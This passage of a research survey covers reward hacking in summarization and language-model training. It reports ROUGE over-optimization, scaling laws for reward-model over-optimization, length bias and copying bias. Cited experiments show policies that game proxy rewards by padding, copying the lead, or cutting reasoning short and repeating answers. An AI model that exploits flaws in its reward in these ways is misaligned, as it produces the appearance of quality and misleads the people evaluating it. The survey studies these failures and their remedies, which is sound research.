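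Böhm and colleagues then trained the same summarizer twice. It scored 40.9 on ROUGE-1 when trained with ROUGE-L as the reward, and 39.2 when trained with the learned reward. But three people who rated summaries of 20 articles on a scale of 1 to 3 preferred the learned-reward version, giving it an average of 2.20 against 1.75 for the ROUGE-L version. It also got the higher rating on 75 percent of the articles. The sample is small, although the difference is statistically significant. The learned-reward version also benefited from a length limit, which stopped it from adding sentences once it had written 1.2 times as many words as the reference.

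Their paper also distinguishes a good metric from a good reward. A metric should rank texts at every level of quality and across different kinds of summary. A reward can be narrower, but it must reliably separate the best summaries from the mediocre and the bad, since training moves the policy toward whatever scores highest. A metric's average correlation with human ratings can hide errors among the highest-scoring summaries.

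### A reward model under growing pressure

Stiennon and colleagues then collected many more judgments and used much larger models, with the 64,832 comparisons and KL-penalized training described earlier. Labelers preferred the summaries of a policy with 1.3 billion parameters to the human reference summaries 61 percent of the time. For a model ten times larger, trained only by imitation, the figure was 43 percent. Longer summaries account for some of this advantage, but the result persuaded many researchers that human preferences were worth collecting.

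Stiennon and colleagues also tested how far they could optimize against a reward model before its scores became useless. They trained a series of policies against an earlier version of the model, using weaker and weaker KL penalties, and had labelers compare each policy's summaries with the references. Light optimization improved the summaries. With more optimization, human preferences diverged from the reward model's predictions and eventually became anti-correlated with them, so people liked the policies with higher predicted quality less. The simple random error described above can't produce this reversal.

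A second experiment used best-of-N sampling, with N up to 2,048, to compare three reward models with ROUGE. A 1.3-billion-parameter model trained by imitation wrote the summaries, and people judged the selected ones. As N increased, quality peaked sooner with ROUGE than with any of the reward models, and at a much lower level. Training on human judgments had produced a better proxy, but optimizing for it too strongly could still lower quality.

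ROUGE also became less informative as the summaries got better. It agreed with labelers on about 57 percent of comparisons between summaries from the imitation models. When the summaries came from a policy trained on human feedback, agreement fell to about 50 percent, no better than chance. The reward models still agreed with labelers on 62 percent of these harder comparisons.

### How far best-of-N moves a policy

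To compare amounts of optimization, researchers usually measure the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the starting one. For best-of-N there is a simple formula:

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

It follows from a short calculation. Let u be the fraction of the starting model's outputs that score below a given output. For one random output, every value of u between 0 and 1 is equally likely. For the best of N, the probability density is N u^(N−1), as *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) sets out, so high values become more likely. The KL divergence is the average of log(N u^(N−1)), which equals log N plus N − 1 times the average of log u. That last average is −1/N, which gives the formula. (The calculation assumes that no two outputs tie.)

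With natural logarithms, choosing the best of 8 gives 2.08 − 0.88 = 1.20, and choosing the best of 512 gives 6.24 − 1.00 = 5.24. So 64 times as many samples move the policy only a little more than four times as far.

Reinforcement learning can move a policy much farther from its starting model than best-of-N can. One of the over-optimized policies of Stiennon and colleagues reached a KL divergence of 250, which by the formula would take best-of-N about 10^109 samples. But KL divergence isn't a fair measure of damage across the two methods. When Stiennon and colleagues compared them at the same average reward, labelers found the summaries about equally good, although the trained policy had moved farther.

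### Scaling laws for over-optimization

Tracing such curves in detail with human judgments is too expensive, so Gao and colleagues replaced the human labelers with a 6-billion-parameter reward model. This "gold" model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses to a broad range of instructions. The researchers then trained smaller proxy reward models on the labels, optimized policies against the proxies, and scored the results with the gold model.

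Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that the gold score R followed one curve for best-of-N and another for reinforcement learning:

R_best-of-N(d) = d(α − βd)

R_RL(d) = d(α − β log d)

The coefficients α and β depend on the reward model and the method. Roughly, α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how strongly over-optimization reduces it. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting level at e (about 2.7) times that distance. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.5, the reinforcement learning curve would peak at d = 2.7 with a gain of 1.36, and by d = 7.4 the policy would be no better than before training.

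Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. Larger proxy models had smaller values of β, so they could be optimized further before the gold score fell. Training the reward models on more comparisons also helped, but those trained on fewer than about 2,000 did hardly better than chance. A larger policy started out better and had less to gain from optimization, but its gold score peaked at nearly the same distance from its starting point as a smaller policy's did.

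The KL penalty let a policy reach a higher proxy score at a given distance from its starting model, but it did not improve the gold score at that distance. In effect, the penalty only stopped training sooner. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on their training settings.

Later work has mostly extended these laws. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examines methods that train a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. With GPT-4's preferences as the measure of quality, the reinforcement-learning formula still fitted the results, with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. Overoptimization evidently persists without an explicit reward model, since the policy can still learn the wrong thing from the comparisons.

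The 2025 paper on inference-time reward hacking partly explains how true reward changes as best-of-N pressure grows. It proves that, under certain conditions on how scores are distributed, true reward changes direction at most once. If it rises and then falls, it can't recover. The theorem also allows a less familiar case in which reward falls first and then rises.

A larger revision concerns the amount of data, for which Gao and colleagues had found no clean law. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose that the achievable gain grows like

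√( min{ log M, K } )

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the allowed KL divergence. Either one can be the bottleneck. A policy that stays close to its starting model can't exploit everything the reward model has learned. And M comparisons give information about at most 2M responses, so even a perfect reader of the data can only choose the best among those. If quality is normally distributed, the expected best of many responses rises only with the square root of the logarithm of their number.

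More data therefore helps very little. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 multiplies √(log M) by only about 1.4. The theory also implies that K should grow in step with log M, so doubling the data justifies only about 0.7 more KL divergence.

Aouad and colleagues tested the data part of the law across that same range, using a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. For the smallest proxy, the formula explained 99.2 percent of the variation in peak quality. A plain logarithm explained almost as much, 99.0 percent, while a straight line in M explained 57.1 percent. The experiments clearly show that returns diminish steeply, but the evidence for the square root comes mainly from the two larger proxies, where statistical tests favored it.

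Nearly all of these curves use a gold model in place of human judges, so they measure the gap between the proxy and the gold model but miss any gap between the gold model and what people want. Aouad and colleagues also didn't train a policy. They chose among, or reweighted, responses that the starting model had already written.

### Must every imperfect proxy fail?

Many writers on AI safety draw a general conclusion from such results, that any imperfect proxy will fail under enough pressure. The argument needs four premises:

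1. The proxy ranks some outputs in the wrong order.
2. The policy can produce the outputs that the proxy overrates.
3. Above some score, the overrated outputs crowd out the good ones.
4. Training continues past that score.

If all four hold, quality eventually falls.

A proxy reward is "unhackable" if no change of policy can raise the proxy while lowering true reward. Aouad and colleagues cite a 2022 result by Skalse and colleagues that, trivial cases aside, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies in the same order as true reward does. Gehrmann concludes that an unhackable reward model is probably impossible. But a hackable proxy is only one for which a harmful change of policy exists, and training may never find that change.

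The optimization method affects whether the policy can reach outputs that the metric overrates. Best-of-N only chooses among texts that the starting model already writes fairly often, while reinforcement learning can make the policy frequently write text that the starting model would almost never have produced, such as the fragments at the end of the Jenson Button summary.

The argument depends on the claim that overrated outputs crowd out good ones. This claim is false when errors are independent and normally distributed, as the formula at the start of this section shows. Gao and colleagues think it holds for reward models because optimization moves the policy outside the range of the training data. A reward model may learn from ordinary answers that some feature always goes with quality, then apply that rule to extreme answers for which it no longer holds. They also cite a 2020 paper by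 Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, which shows that optimizing a proxy that omits some of the features people care about can, under certain conditions, cause an unlimited loss.

ROUGE-L complicates the general claim that optimizing hard for a flawed proxy harms quality. When precision and recall both count, only a word-for-word copy of the reference gets a perfect score, and the reference is usually a decent summary. A system that could see the reference would therefore usually produce a decent summary even under unlimited optimization. In practice, a summarizer can't see the reference and has to predict which words it will contain, so a string of likely words may have a higher expected score than a well-formed sentence. The harm therefore depends on what information the policy has access to as well as on the proxy's flaws.

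The theory of Aouad and colleagues contains a cleaner counterexample. Their ideal proxy scores each response by its expected quality given all the comparisons, so a response gets an average score if the data contain no information about it. A policy that optimizes this proxy harder stops improving once it has used all the available information, but on average it never gets worse. The proxy is imperfect because it has little information about most responses, but it isn't overconfident about them. Over-optimization becomes possible when a proxy gives high scores to texts without good grounds, and ordinary reward-model training does nothing to prevent this.

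The last premise, that training continues too long, is the one developers can most directly control, because they can stop early. But the proxy's score keeps rising even as quality falls, so someone has to measure quality independently, as Stiennon and colleagues did with their labelers. If quality rises and then falls only once, developers can find a good stopping point by increasing the pressure until people's ratings drop, then going back a step.

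Another option is to refresh the data. Developers collect new comparisons of the current policy's outputs, train a new reward model, and continue from there. Gao and colleagues calculate the benefit by assuming that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. Splitting a total distance d into k rounds then raises the final score by

β d log k

In the invented example above, a policy at d = 7.4 had lost all its gains, but with four rounds it would be 5.1 points ahead. The law is surely optimistic for large k, and Gao and colleagues expect it to break down when the rounds become very short. New rounds also don't reduce the random errors captured by α, and each one requires more human labor.

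Developers can counter the overconfidence directly with an ensemble, which means training several reward models and using, for example, the lowest of their scores. An odd text that one model overrates then gets a low reward if another model scores it low. A text that all the models overrate still gets a high reward, and this is likely to happen often when they learn from the same comparisons. Aouad and colleagues cite several papers in which ensembles or similarly cautious scoring reduced over-optimization. In one of these, Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) conclude that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

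The universal claim is therefore too strong, because a wrong proxy can still level off harmlessly. But there is good evidence for the narrower claim that a fixed, learned proxy usually overrates some texts that a strong optimizer can find, and that the proxy's score doesn't show when the optimizer has started finding them.

### From mixed objectives to the KL penalty

Reward models failed in almost the same way as ROUGE. In both cases, moderate optimization improved the summaries and heavy optimization made them worse, while the score kept rising. Stiennon and colleagues noted the parallel, citing Paulus and colleagues. With learned rewards, quality peaked after more optimization and at a higher level.

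The main remedy also carried over, in a changed form. Both the mixed objective and the KL penalty tie the policy to a model of ordinary human writing. The mixed objective came first in summarization, but Stiennon and colleagues credit their KL penalty to work on dialogue systems.

Imitation penalizes a policy for giving too little probability to human summaries, whereas the KL penalty penalizes it for writing text that the starting model would be unlikely to write. Suppose a policy behaves normally half the time and otherwise produces a nonsense string to which the starting model gave a probability of e^(−50). Every human summary is now half as probable, so the imitation loss rises by only log 2, or 0.69, while the KL divergence rises to about 24. A KL penalty is therefore much better suited to discouraging high-scoring nonsense, which may be one reason imitation did not fix the ROUGE model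 of Scialom and colleagues.

Neither constraint corrects the proxy. If Gao and colleagues' finding about early stopping holds generally, a KL penalty limits how far the policy moves in a bad direction but does not improve the direction. Summarization's experience with ROUGE gave developers of reward models a sound way to limit the damage, but they still need human judgments of the policy's own outputs to decide where to set the limit.

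## Length mistaken for quality

A longer summary has room for more facts, so readers can have good reasons to prefer it. Length bias is a preference for longer (or shorter) text beyond what its quality warrants. A score should rise when a summary adds an important fact, but it is biased if padding raises it.

To separate the effect of length from that of quality, researchers need texts that differ in length but not in quality. They can never be sure the texts are equally good, because they can't measure quality exactly, which is why they use proxies. The reliability of a study of length bias therefore depends largely on how well it held quality constant.

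### What extra words do to a ROUGE score

If a 10-word candidate shares 6 words with a 10-word reference, its recall and precision are both 0.6, and so is its F1, which weights the two equally. A 30-word candidate that shares 9 words with the same reference has a recall of 0.9 and a precision of 0.3, for an F1 of 0.45. The longer candidate scores much higher on recall but clearly lower on F1.

F1 may look like a cure for length bias, but it penalizes extra words only under certain conditions. If k words match, and the reference and the candidate have m and n words, then

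F1 = 2k / (m + n)

Each extra word adds 1 to the denominator of F1, and adds 2 to the numerator if it matches. So an extra word raises F1 on average if its chance of matching is more than half the current F1. The short candidate above has an F1 of 0.6, so extra words would have to match more than 30 percent of the time to raise it. Only 3 of the 20 extra words in the long candidate matched, or 15 percent, so F1 fell. But summarizers of CNN/Daily Mail articles typically score around 0.4 or less. At 0.4, any word with more than a 20 percent chance of matching raises F1 on average.

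NIST's evaluations hid the problem by giving every system the same word limit, and researchers who built news summarizers between 2000 and 2015 generally did the same. Neural summarizers then began to produce summaries of varying lengths, and researchers switched from recall to F1, reasoning that F1 can penalize long summaries.

Sun, Shapira and colleagues (2019), in *How to Compare Summarizers without Target Length?*, tested how summary length affects F1. They had the same systems summarize CNN/Daily Mail articles at many different lengths, which held the summarizing method constant. F1 rose steeply with length up to about 100 words, then declined slowly. Even a system that picked sentences at random followed this curve. The 16 systems they then compared averaged 43 to 85 words per summary, so all of them fell in the range where longer summaries tend to score higher.

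Their correction divides a system's F1 by the F1 of a random system with the same average length. A ratio of 1.4 means that the system did 40 percent better than chance selection would have done in the same space. These are five of the results:

| System | Average words | ROUGE-1 F1 | F1 of random system | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural extractor with compression | 43 | 0.362 | 0.245 | 1.473 |
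| Same extractor without compression | 82 | 0.409 | 0.296 | 1.384 |
| Lead-3 (first three sentences of the article) | 85 | 0.401 | 0.296 | 1.351 |
| Best system of See and colleagues | 62 | 0.392 | 0.280 | 1.403 |
| "Bottom-up" abstractive system | 55 | 0.412 | 0.272 | 1.517 |

The random system gained five points from length alone when its summaries grew from 43 to 85 words, a larger gain than many papers reported as progress. Many neural systems couldn't beat Lead-3, but it also produced the longest summaries of the 16 systems. It beats the system of See and colleagues on F1 but loses to it once length is taken into account. Compressing the extracted sentences lowers F1 but improves the ratio. The bottom-up system does well on both measures, so its lead over the others in the table doesn't come from length.

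Sun and colleagues point out that a short summary can more easily beat its random counterpart by a large factor, so using the ratio to correct for length may favor short summaries. Among the 16 systems, the correlation with length was 0.49 for F1 and 0.19 for the ratio, which suggests that the correction helped more than it distorted.

People also rated longer summaries higher. In a small experiment with crowd workers, Sun and colleagues took a baseline that copies the opening of an article and raised its limit from 50 words to 110. On a scale of 1 to 7, the rating for capturing the key points rose from 4.13 to 5.22. The higher rating may be deserved, since the longer version includes nearly everything in the shorter one. However, the workers penalized the extra length only slightly. Their rating for how efficiently the summaries made their main point fell from 4.58 to 4.32.

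In a stricter test, Guo and Vosoughi (*Length Does Matter*, 2023) shuffled machine summaries among articles, so that each metric compared a summary with the reference for an unrelated article. None of these pairings contained a good summary, so any remaining advantage for longer summaries had to come mostly from the metric. On CNN/Daily Mail, moving a summary up by ten percentiles in length raised its expected ROUGE-1 score by 0.72 points with the correct pairings and by 0.46 points after shuffling. Of the 14 metrics they tested, 13 gave higher scores to longer summaries in at least one shuffled dataset. BERTScore gave longer summaries lower scores, perhaps because a long text dilutes the meaning being matched.

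### Reward models learn the same preference

A reward model can learn to favor longer texts if the people who supplied the comparisons tended to choose the longer text, even though the model doesn't count matches with a reference.

Stiennon and colleagues restricted the length of the human summaries, but their policies still learned to write longer ones. Length explained about a third of the 6.7-billion-parameter policy's advantage over a model of the same size trained only by imitation. When the researchers controlled for length, the rate at which labelers preferred the policy's summaries to the human references fell by about 5 percentage points, to about 65 percent. Length therefore didn't account for most of the improvement, but a comparison that ignored it would have overstated the gain in quality.

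The reward model itself also favored longer summaries. Labelers made small edits that improved existing summaries, and a separate group of people then chose the edited version 84.1 percent of the time. The larger reward model scored it higher almost as often, 82.8 percent of the time. When the edit also shortened the summary, the figures fell to 76.4 percent for people and 62.6 percent for the model. People were somewhat biased against shorter summaries, and the model was much more biased. It may have learned the bias from its labelers and exaggerated it.

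The model was good at detecting errors about who did what to whom. When Stiennon and colleagues swapped the roles of the people in a summary, it scored the original higher 97.2 percent of the time, whereas ROUGE-1 can't detect such a swap. Training on human choices had mostly solved that problem, but the model still scored summaries too highly for being long.

### Training on length alone

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) asked how much of the gain from reinforcement learning comes from longer answers. They used three datasets of preferences about helpfulness. WebGPT has human judgments of long answers to questions. Stack has pairs of answers from technical forums, labeled by upvotes. RLCD has pairs of dialogue replies written by a language model, which was prompted to be helpful in one and unhelpful in the other. For each dataset, they trained a reward model and then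 a policy with 7 billion parameters.

To separate the effect of length from other improvements, one study grouped answers by length in 20-token ranges and compared rewards before and after training within each group. If training improves answers of a given length, rewards rise within groups. If it only makes answers longer, they move into groups that already had higher rewards.

They then replaced the learned reward with one that looks only at length:

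reward = 1 − | length / L − 1 |

The reward depends only on an answer's length. It equals 1 when the answer has exactly the target length L and falls as the answer gets shorter or longer. The researchers set L somewhat longer than the starting model's usual answers. Language models acting as judges then compared each trained policy with its starting model.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
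| Average tokens before and after training on the learned reward | 100, 230 | 203, 257 | 59, 94 |
| Share of reward gain found at equal length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate after training on the learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate after training on length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate for the longest of 8 answers, no training | 48% | 57% | 52% |

A reward based only on length worked about as well as one learned from tens of thousands of preferences. The last row of the table is partial evidence that the judges were not simply favoring any method that produced long answers. On WebGPT, the longest of eight answers from the starting model averaged 141 tokens and won 48 percent of the time. The policy trained on length averaged only 118 tokens but won 56 percent of the time, so the training had evidently changed more than the length of the answers.

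Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty explains why rewarding length alone can improve answers. The easiest way to lengthen an answer is to repeat or pad it, but the penalty discourages this, so the policy may add description and detail instead. Without the penalty, the length-only policies for WebGPT and RLCD wrote longer answers but won only 53 and 51 percent of their comparisons. If this explanation is right, length was a fairly good proxy for quality in these starting models because their answers were too short, and a reward model that learned little besides length could appear to have learned much more.

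The 2 percent figure for WebGPT is less reliable than it looks because training lengthened the answers so much that few old and new ones were close enough in length to compare. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer, the share was 15 percent. The method also counts all reward gained through longer answers as an effect of length, even when the extra words contain useful information.

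The preference data favor longer answers only slightly. Always choosing the longer answer would match the recorded preference 56 percent of the time on WebGPT, 60 percent on Stack and 63 percent on RLCD. But among answers to the same question, the resulting reward models' scores had a correlation with length of between 0.55 and 0.72. A weak pattern can dominate a reward model if it is the easiest one to learn, and Singhal and colleagues traced the correlation to which pairs the models learned most easily. The models never became confident on most pairs. The pairs they learned well were mostly ones in which the longer answer had won, and their most confident mistakes were mostly on pairs in which the shorter one had.

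Balancing the data, so that longer answers win no more often than shorter ones, helped only on Stack, where it removed almost all of the correlation with length. The resulting policy wrote shorter answers than the starting model and beat the ordinary trained policy 57 percent of the time. On WebGPT, the reward model trained on balanced data was barely better than chance, and on RLCD the correlation with length hardly changed. Length can therefore be removed from a reward without loss when the data contain other learnable signs of quality, and WebGPT seems to have had very few.

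### Ways to take length out of a score

Some remedies change how the reward model learns. *ODIN* (2024) describes a reward model with two heads, final layers that each turn the network's internal representation of a text into a score. Both heads learn from the same human comparisons, but the training loss pushes information about length into one and quality into the other. Developers discard the length head before reinforcement learning, so the policy trains only on the quality head. This method can separate length from quality only to the extent that they vary independently in the comparisons. If the better answer was nearly always the longer one, no loss function can recover how people would have judged a short answer with the same content.

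Other remedies correct the scores of a finished reward model. The simplest is a length penalty, which subtracts a fixed amount for every character. A more careful correction uses regression to estimate the average reward at each length and subtracts it, leaving only how much better or worse an answer scores than others of its length. Sun and colleagues made a similar correction with their random system, but used division instead of subtraction and random answers instead of real ones.

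*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) compared both corrections with its own method, which edits individual neurons. One of the reward models it tested, FsfairX, picked the better answer 95.1 percent of the time when that answer was longer and 77.9 percent when it was shorter. The regression changed these figures to 93.5 and 86.0 percent, but on another benchmark it seriously reduced accuracy on pairs where the more elaborate answer was the right one.

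Regression can also correct the final comparison between models. AlpacaEval is a benchmark on which a strong language model judges a system's answers against those of a fixed baseline. Its first versions reported a raw win rate, which developers could raise by making their models wordier. Since 2024 it has also reported a length-controlled win rate, from a method by Dubois and colleagues. They fit a model of the judge's choices, roughly of the form

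log-odds of winning = advantage of the system + b × (difference in length) + difficulty of the instruction

They then set the difference in length to zero, keep everything else the same, and average the predicted probabilities. Suppose a system has an advantage of 0.2 in log-odds on a typical instruction, and its longer answers add another 0.5. The total of 0.7 corresponds to a win rate of 67 percent. Without the contribution from length, the win rate is 55 percent.

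Correcting win rates for length can reverse which of two models looks better. Shinoda and colleagues used a reward model called GRM to choose training examples for a small Llama model, with and without a length penalty. The penalty cut the average length of the trained model's answers by 28 percent. It lowered the model's raw win rate from 47.5 to 40.2 percent but raised its length-controlled win rate from 37.5 to 44.5 percent.

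Public arenas use the same idea with human voters. On Chatbot Arena, visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site fits a strength score to each model, using the same formula to predict votes as the reward-model loss, and ranks the models by score. Style control adds terms for differences in length and in the number of headings, lists and bold passages. The fit then attributes part of each win to style, and the adjusted ranking uses only the strength scores.

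These regressions can't show why longer answers win. If they win because they contain more, the length term absorbs some of the credit they deserve, and the correction removes it. In a study of summarization, Guo and Vosoughi estimated how far a summary's length had raised its score and subtracted various fractions of that amount. Average agreement across the metrics with human coherence rankings of 14 systems was highest when they subtracted only a quarter. The ideal fraction surely varies with the task, and coherence is only one part of quality, but this result is a reason to doubt that a fair score should be uncorrelated with length.

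### How much bias remains in 2026

Length bias in current reward models is weaker than it was in 2023, and it no longer always favors long answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, where a correct answer stays correct however long it is. Each problem had an incorrect solution and a correct one, both about 180 words long, and a padded version of the correct one that averaged 477 words. The table gives the percentage of problems on which each model scored the correct solution above the incorrect one.

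| Reward model | Concise correct solution | Padded correct solution |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (from 2023) | 49.5 | 83.7 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2 | 56.2 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2 | 67.7 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9 | 71.0 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3 | 67.5 |

The oldest model couldn't distinguish correct solutions from wrong ones when their lengths were similar, so its 83.7 percent comes almost entirely from a preference for long text. The four newer models prefer short text. Their developers had chosen training data to prevent a preference for wordiness, and apparently overcorrected. A reward model can reasonably score a padded correct solution below a concise one, but not below a wrong one. A small language model wrote the padding and may have introduced some errors, which would account for part of the drop.

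On a broader benchmark, rewards from all five models still rose with length, with correlations from 0.27 for Skywork-Llama-8B to 0.61 for DeBERTa. These figures don't measure bias by themselves, because they pool answers to many different prompts, and some prompts need longer answers. Training and best-of-N depend on how a model ranks answers to the same prompt. For answers to the same prompt, Fein and colleagues found correlations that averaged only 0.10 in absolute value, compared with 0.55 to 0.72 for the earlier reward models. The two studies used different prompts, but that probably doesn't explain such a large gap.

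Reward models do worse on harder tests. In *BiasReducer*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) collected pairs of answers from a public arena in which the voters' choice conflicted with usual stylistic preferences, such as length. Five reward models agreed with the voters on 20 to 51 percent of these pairs, averaging 33 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. An edit to the models' final layer raised the average by 18 points, to about the level of guessing. Because the researchers selected pairs on which style is misleading, these figures don't measure how often the models err on ordinary answers, but they do show that most of these models favor style when it conflicts with quality.

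One of the lowest scores, 23 percent, went to a model from the same Skywork family that penalized padding in the mathematics test. The two results are compatible because style covers more than length. Still, a developer can't assume that a reward model has the same length bias on every task, or that one number can describe it. Length is also only one of several biases that these studies found.

### When longer answers really are worse

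Making the reward independent of length, as most corrections try to do, is the wrong aim if length carries real information about quality. *Unlocking the Critic* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which it did. Reinforcement learning often uses a second network, called a critic, that learns to predict whether an answer will turn out to be correct. The researchers trained a critic on mathematics problems, froze it, and used its prediction as the reward for further training. Because a program could check the final answers, they knew which solutions were correct and could hold quality constant more exactly than any study of summaries can.

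Among 16,384 solutions, the critic's average score fell from 0.88 for the shortest tenth to 0.13 for those that reached the length limit. Over the same range, the share of correct solutions fell from 92 to 14 percent, so most of the decline in the score was justified. But the score also fell among correct solutions alone, from 0.92 to 0.61, as they got longer. For solutions to the same problem with the same outcome, the correlation between score and length was −0.43.

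That remainder was enough to ruin the training. In an early run that used the uncorrected score as the reward, the policy shortened its solutions by 73 percent within 100 steps, in effect ceasing to reason, and its accuracy on test problems fell by 17 points.

Li and colleagues estimated the bias separately for correct and incorrect solutions before subtracting it, to avoid removing the part that reflects correctness. They applied different amounts of the correction in four runs and measured its strength as a percentage of the score gap between correct and incorrect solutions. The accuracy figures are percentages on a mathematics competition, where the starting policy scored 21.2.

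| Strength of debiasing | Change in response length | Peak accuracy | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −35.2% | 23.8 | 17.1 |
| 16% | −4.2% | 24.2 | 22.1 |
| 34% | +12.8% | 25.4 | 19.6 |
| 56% | +33.6% | 29.2 | 16.2 |

The policy's outputs got shorter during training with no correction and longer with the strongest correction. The runs lasted from 87 to 257 steps, and those with stronger correction ran longer. This may exaggerate the trend, but it can't explain the change of direction. No correction strength produced a gain that was both large and lasting. The run with the highest peak also ended lowest, and by then the policy stated its answer an average of 68 times per solution, up from about twice at the start.

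Going by the table, a strength near 20 percent would keep length about constant, but constant length isn't the goal either, and the 16 percent run gained very little. A correction that is right on average can still be wrong for particular kinds of solution. Li and colleagues found that after a correction, the score still fell with length among correct solutions and now rose with length among incorrect ones. During training, a policy can exploit whichever error raises its reward.

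They kept the correction but made the reward pass or fail. A solution earns 1 if its corrected score is above a cut-off of about 0.52, and 0 otherwise. Once a solution passes, changing its length earns nothing more, so the remaining bias matters only for solutions near the cut-off. In three runs of more than 300 steps, solution length stayed within 13 percent of its starting value. On four test sets, one of these policies averaged 41.1 percent, against 41.8 for a policy trained with the checking program itself. However, no pass-or-fail run reached the temporary peak of 29.2. The reward also gradually became more lenient. By step 300, the share of solutions it passed was about 5 percentage points higher than the share that were correct, so the cut-off slowed over-optimization without ending it. These results come from one 4-billion-parameter model on problems with checkable answers.

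### Equal length as a shared remedy

Length bias affects reward models as it did ROUGE, and the best way to detect it is still to compare texts of equal length. AlpacaEval's regression is a more flexible version of the random system that Sun and colleagues used. But ROUGE's response to length follows from its formula, and a random summarizer can reveal it without human judgments. With a reward model, developers have to measure even the direction of the bias, and they have to measure it again for each new model and type of task.

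Comparing summaries at equal length also works better for evaluation than for training, where a policy can exploit a small error in the length correction for hundreds of steps. Fixing the length in the task itself, as NIST did, leaves much less to exploit, and developers can still do this wherever users want answers of a known length. The limit has to be strict, though. Stiennon and colleagues allowed a range of only 24 tokens, and length still accounted for a third of their largest policy's advantage.

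## Copying mistaken for good summarizing

Copying, like length, often accompanies quality in a summary. Copied sentences are usually grammatical and true, so a proxy that rewards copying will often give high scores to decent summaries, but it will also give them to summaries that repeat unimportant sentences.

Extractiveness is the degree to which a summary reuses the wording of its source. The simplest measure is the share of the summary's n-grams, or of its whole sentences, that also occur in the source. *Newsroom* (Grusky, Naaman and Artzi, 2018), which introduced a large collection of news summaries, offers two finer measures. Both start from the runs of words that a summary shares with its source. If |f| is the length of a run and |S| the length of the summary, then

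coverage = (1/|S|) Σ |f|

density = (1/|S|) Σ |f|²

Coverage is the share of the summary's words that belong to runs copied from the source. Density is the sum of the squared lengths of those runs, divided by the number of words in the summary, so it is higher when the runs are long. A ten-word summary with copied runs of three and four words has a coverage of 0.7 and a density of (9 + 16)/10 = 2.5. With the same coverage, the density would be 0.7 if the seven copied words were scattered singly and 4.9 if they formed one run.

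How much copying one finds depends heavily on the measure. *Abstractiveness Metrics for Evaluating Text Summarization* (2026) reports that in a sample of 50 CNN/Daily Mail articles, only 17 percent of the content of the human summaries was new. Stiennon and colleagues used a stricter measure, the longest series of word pairs that appears in the same order in both texts, and found that it made up 37 percent of the human summaries' word pairs. People who summarize news evidently reuse an article's words much more than its phrases.

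Extractiveness is also separate from faithfulness and from quality. A summary that copies only an article's least important sentence is completely extractive and probably faithful, but it is bad. A good paraphrase may be just as faithful with hardly any copying.

### Why copying works so well on news

Journalists usually put the most newsworthy facts first and the background later, a layout they call the inverted pyramid. In *Neural Text Summarization*, Kryściński, Keskar and colleagues (2019) asked annotators to select the most important sentences in 100 CNN/Daily Mail articles. Nearly 60 percent of the selections came from the first third of the article, about 25 percent from the second and 15 percent from the last.

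Lead-3 exploits this layout by copying an article's first three sentences, which requires no understanding of the text. It scored 40.2 on ROUGE-1, higher than five of the 13 neural systems that Kryściński and colleagues compared with it and only 1.4 points below the best.

They then scored the same systems using lead-3 instead of the human summary as the reference. ROUGE-1 rose from about 40 to between 52 and 79. Every system, including the ten abstractive ones, shared more words with the opening of the article than with the summary it was supposed to imitate.

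Training on news encourages models to copy the lead. *Countering the Effects of Lead Bias in News Summarization* (2019) describes an experiment by Kedzie and colleagues in which trained extractors took up to 58 percent of their sentences from the lead. When the researchers shuffled the sentences in the training documents, performance dropped considerably for news but not for other kinds of text.

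The opening is also a safe guess because people disagree about what else matters. Kryściński and colleagues had five people summarize each article and mark the sentences they had used. Articles averaged 16.6 sentences, of which an average of only 0.6 got three or more votes. Giving the writers three questions to answer raised this to 1.4. A system that can't predict which details one writer will choose does well on average by choosing the opening.

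A high ROUGE score on news doesn't show whether a system can identify important information or only copies from the start of the article, where journalists put it. The difference would become obvious on books or legal documents, which aren't organized this way.

### A policy that learned to copy from human choices

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) found in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* that their human labelers liked copied text very much.

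This was OpenAI's first attempt to train a summarizer on human comparisons, a year before "Learning to summarize from human feedback". The policy started as the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, a general language model, and had never trained on human summaries. Labelers from Scale AI chose the best of four summaries of a text. A reward model learned from their choices, and the policy trained on its scores with a KL penalty. Data collection was online, meaning labelers judged the policy's latest summaries as it trained. The researchers retrained the reward model 19 times, using 60,000 labels for each dataset.

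The resulting policy copied whole sentences 71 percent of the time on TL;DR and 98 percent of the time on CNN/Daily Mail. Labelers preferred its summaries to the human references 96 percent of the time on TL;DR and 84 percent on CNN/Daily Mail. They preferred Lead-3 to the references even more often, 97 and 89 percent of the time, and preferred it to the trained policy 55 and 60 percent of the time.

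Ziegler and colleagues called their models "smart copiers" because the models didn't always copy from the beginning of a post. On TL;DR, 28 percent of the policy's summaries opened with the post's first three words, but only 0.2 percent did when the post began with a greeting or filler such as "hi" or "okay". Much of this skill may have come from GPT-2, which also skipped such openings before any training on human choices.

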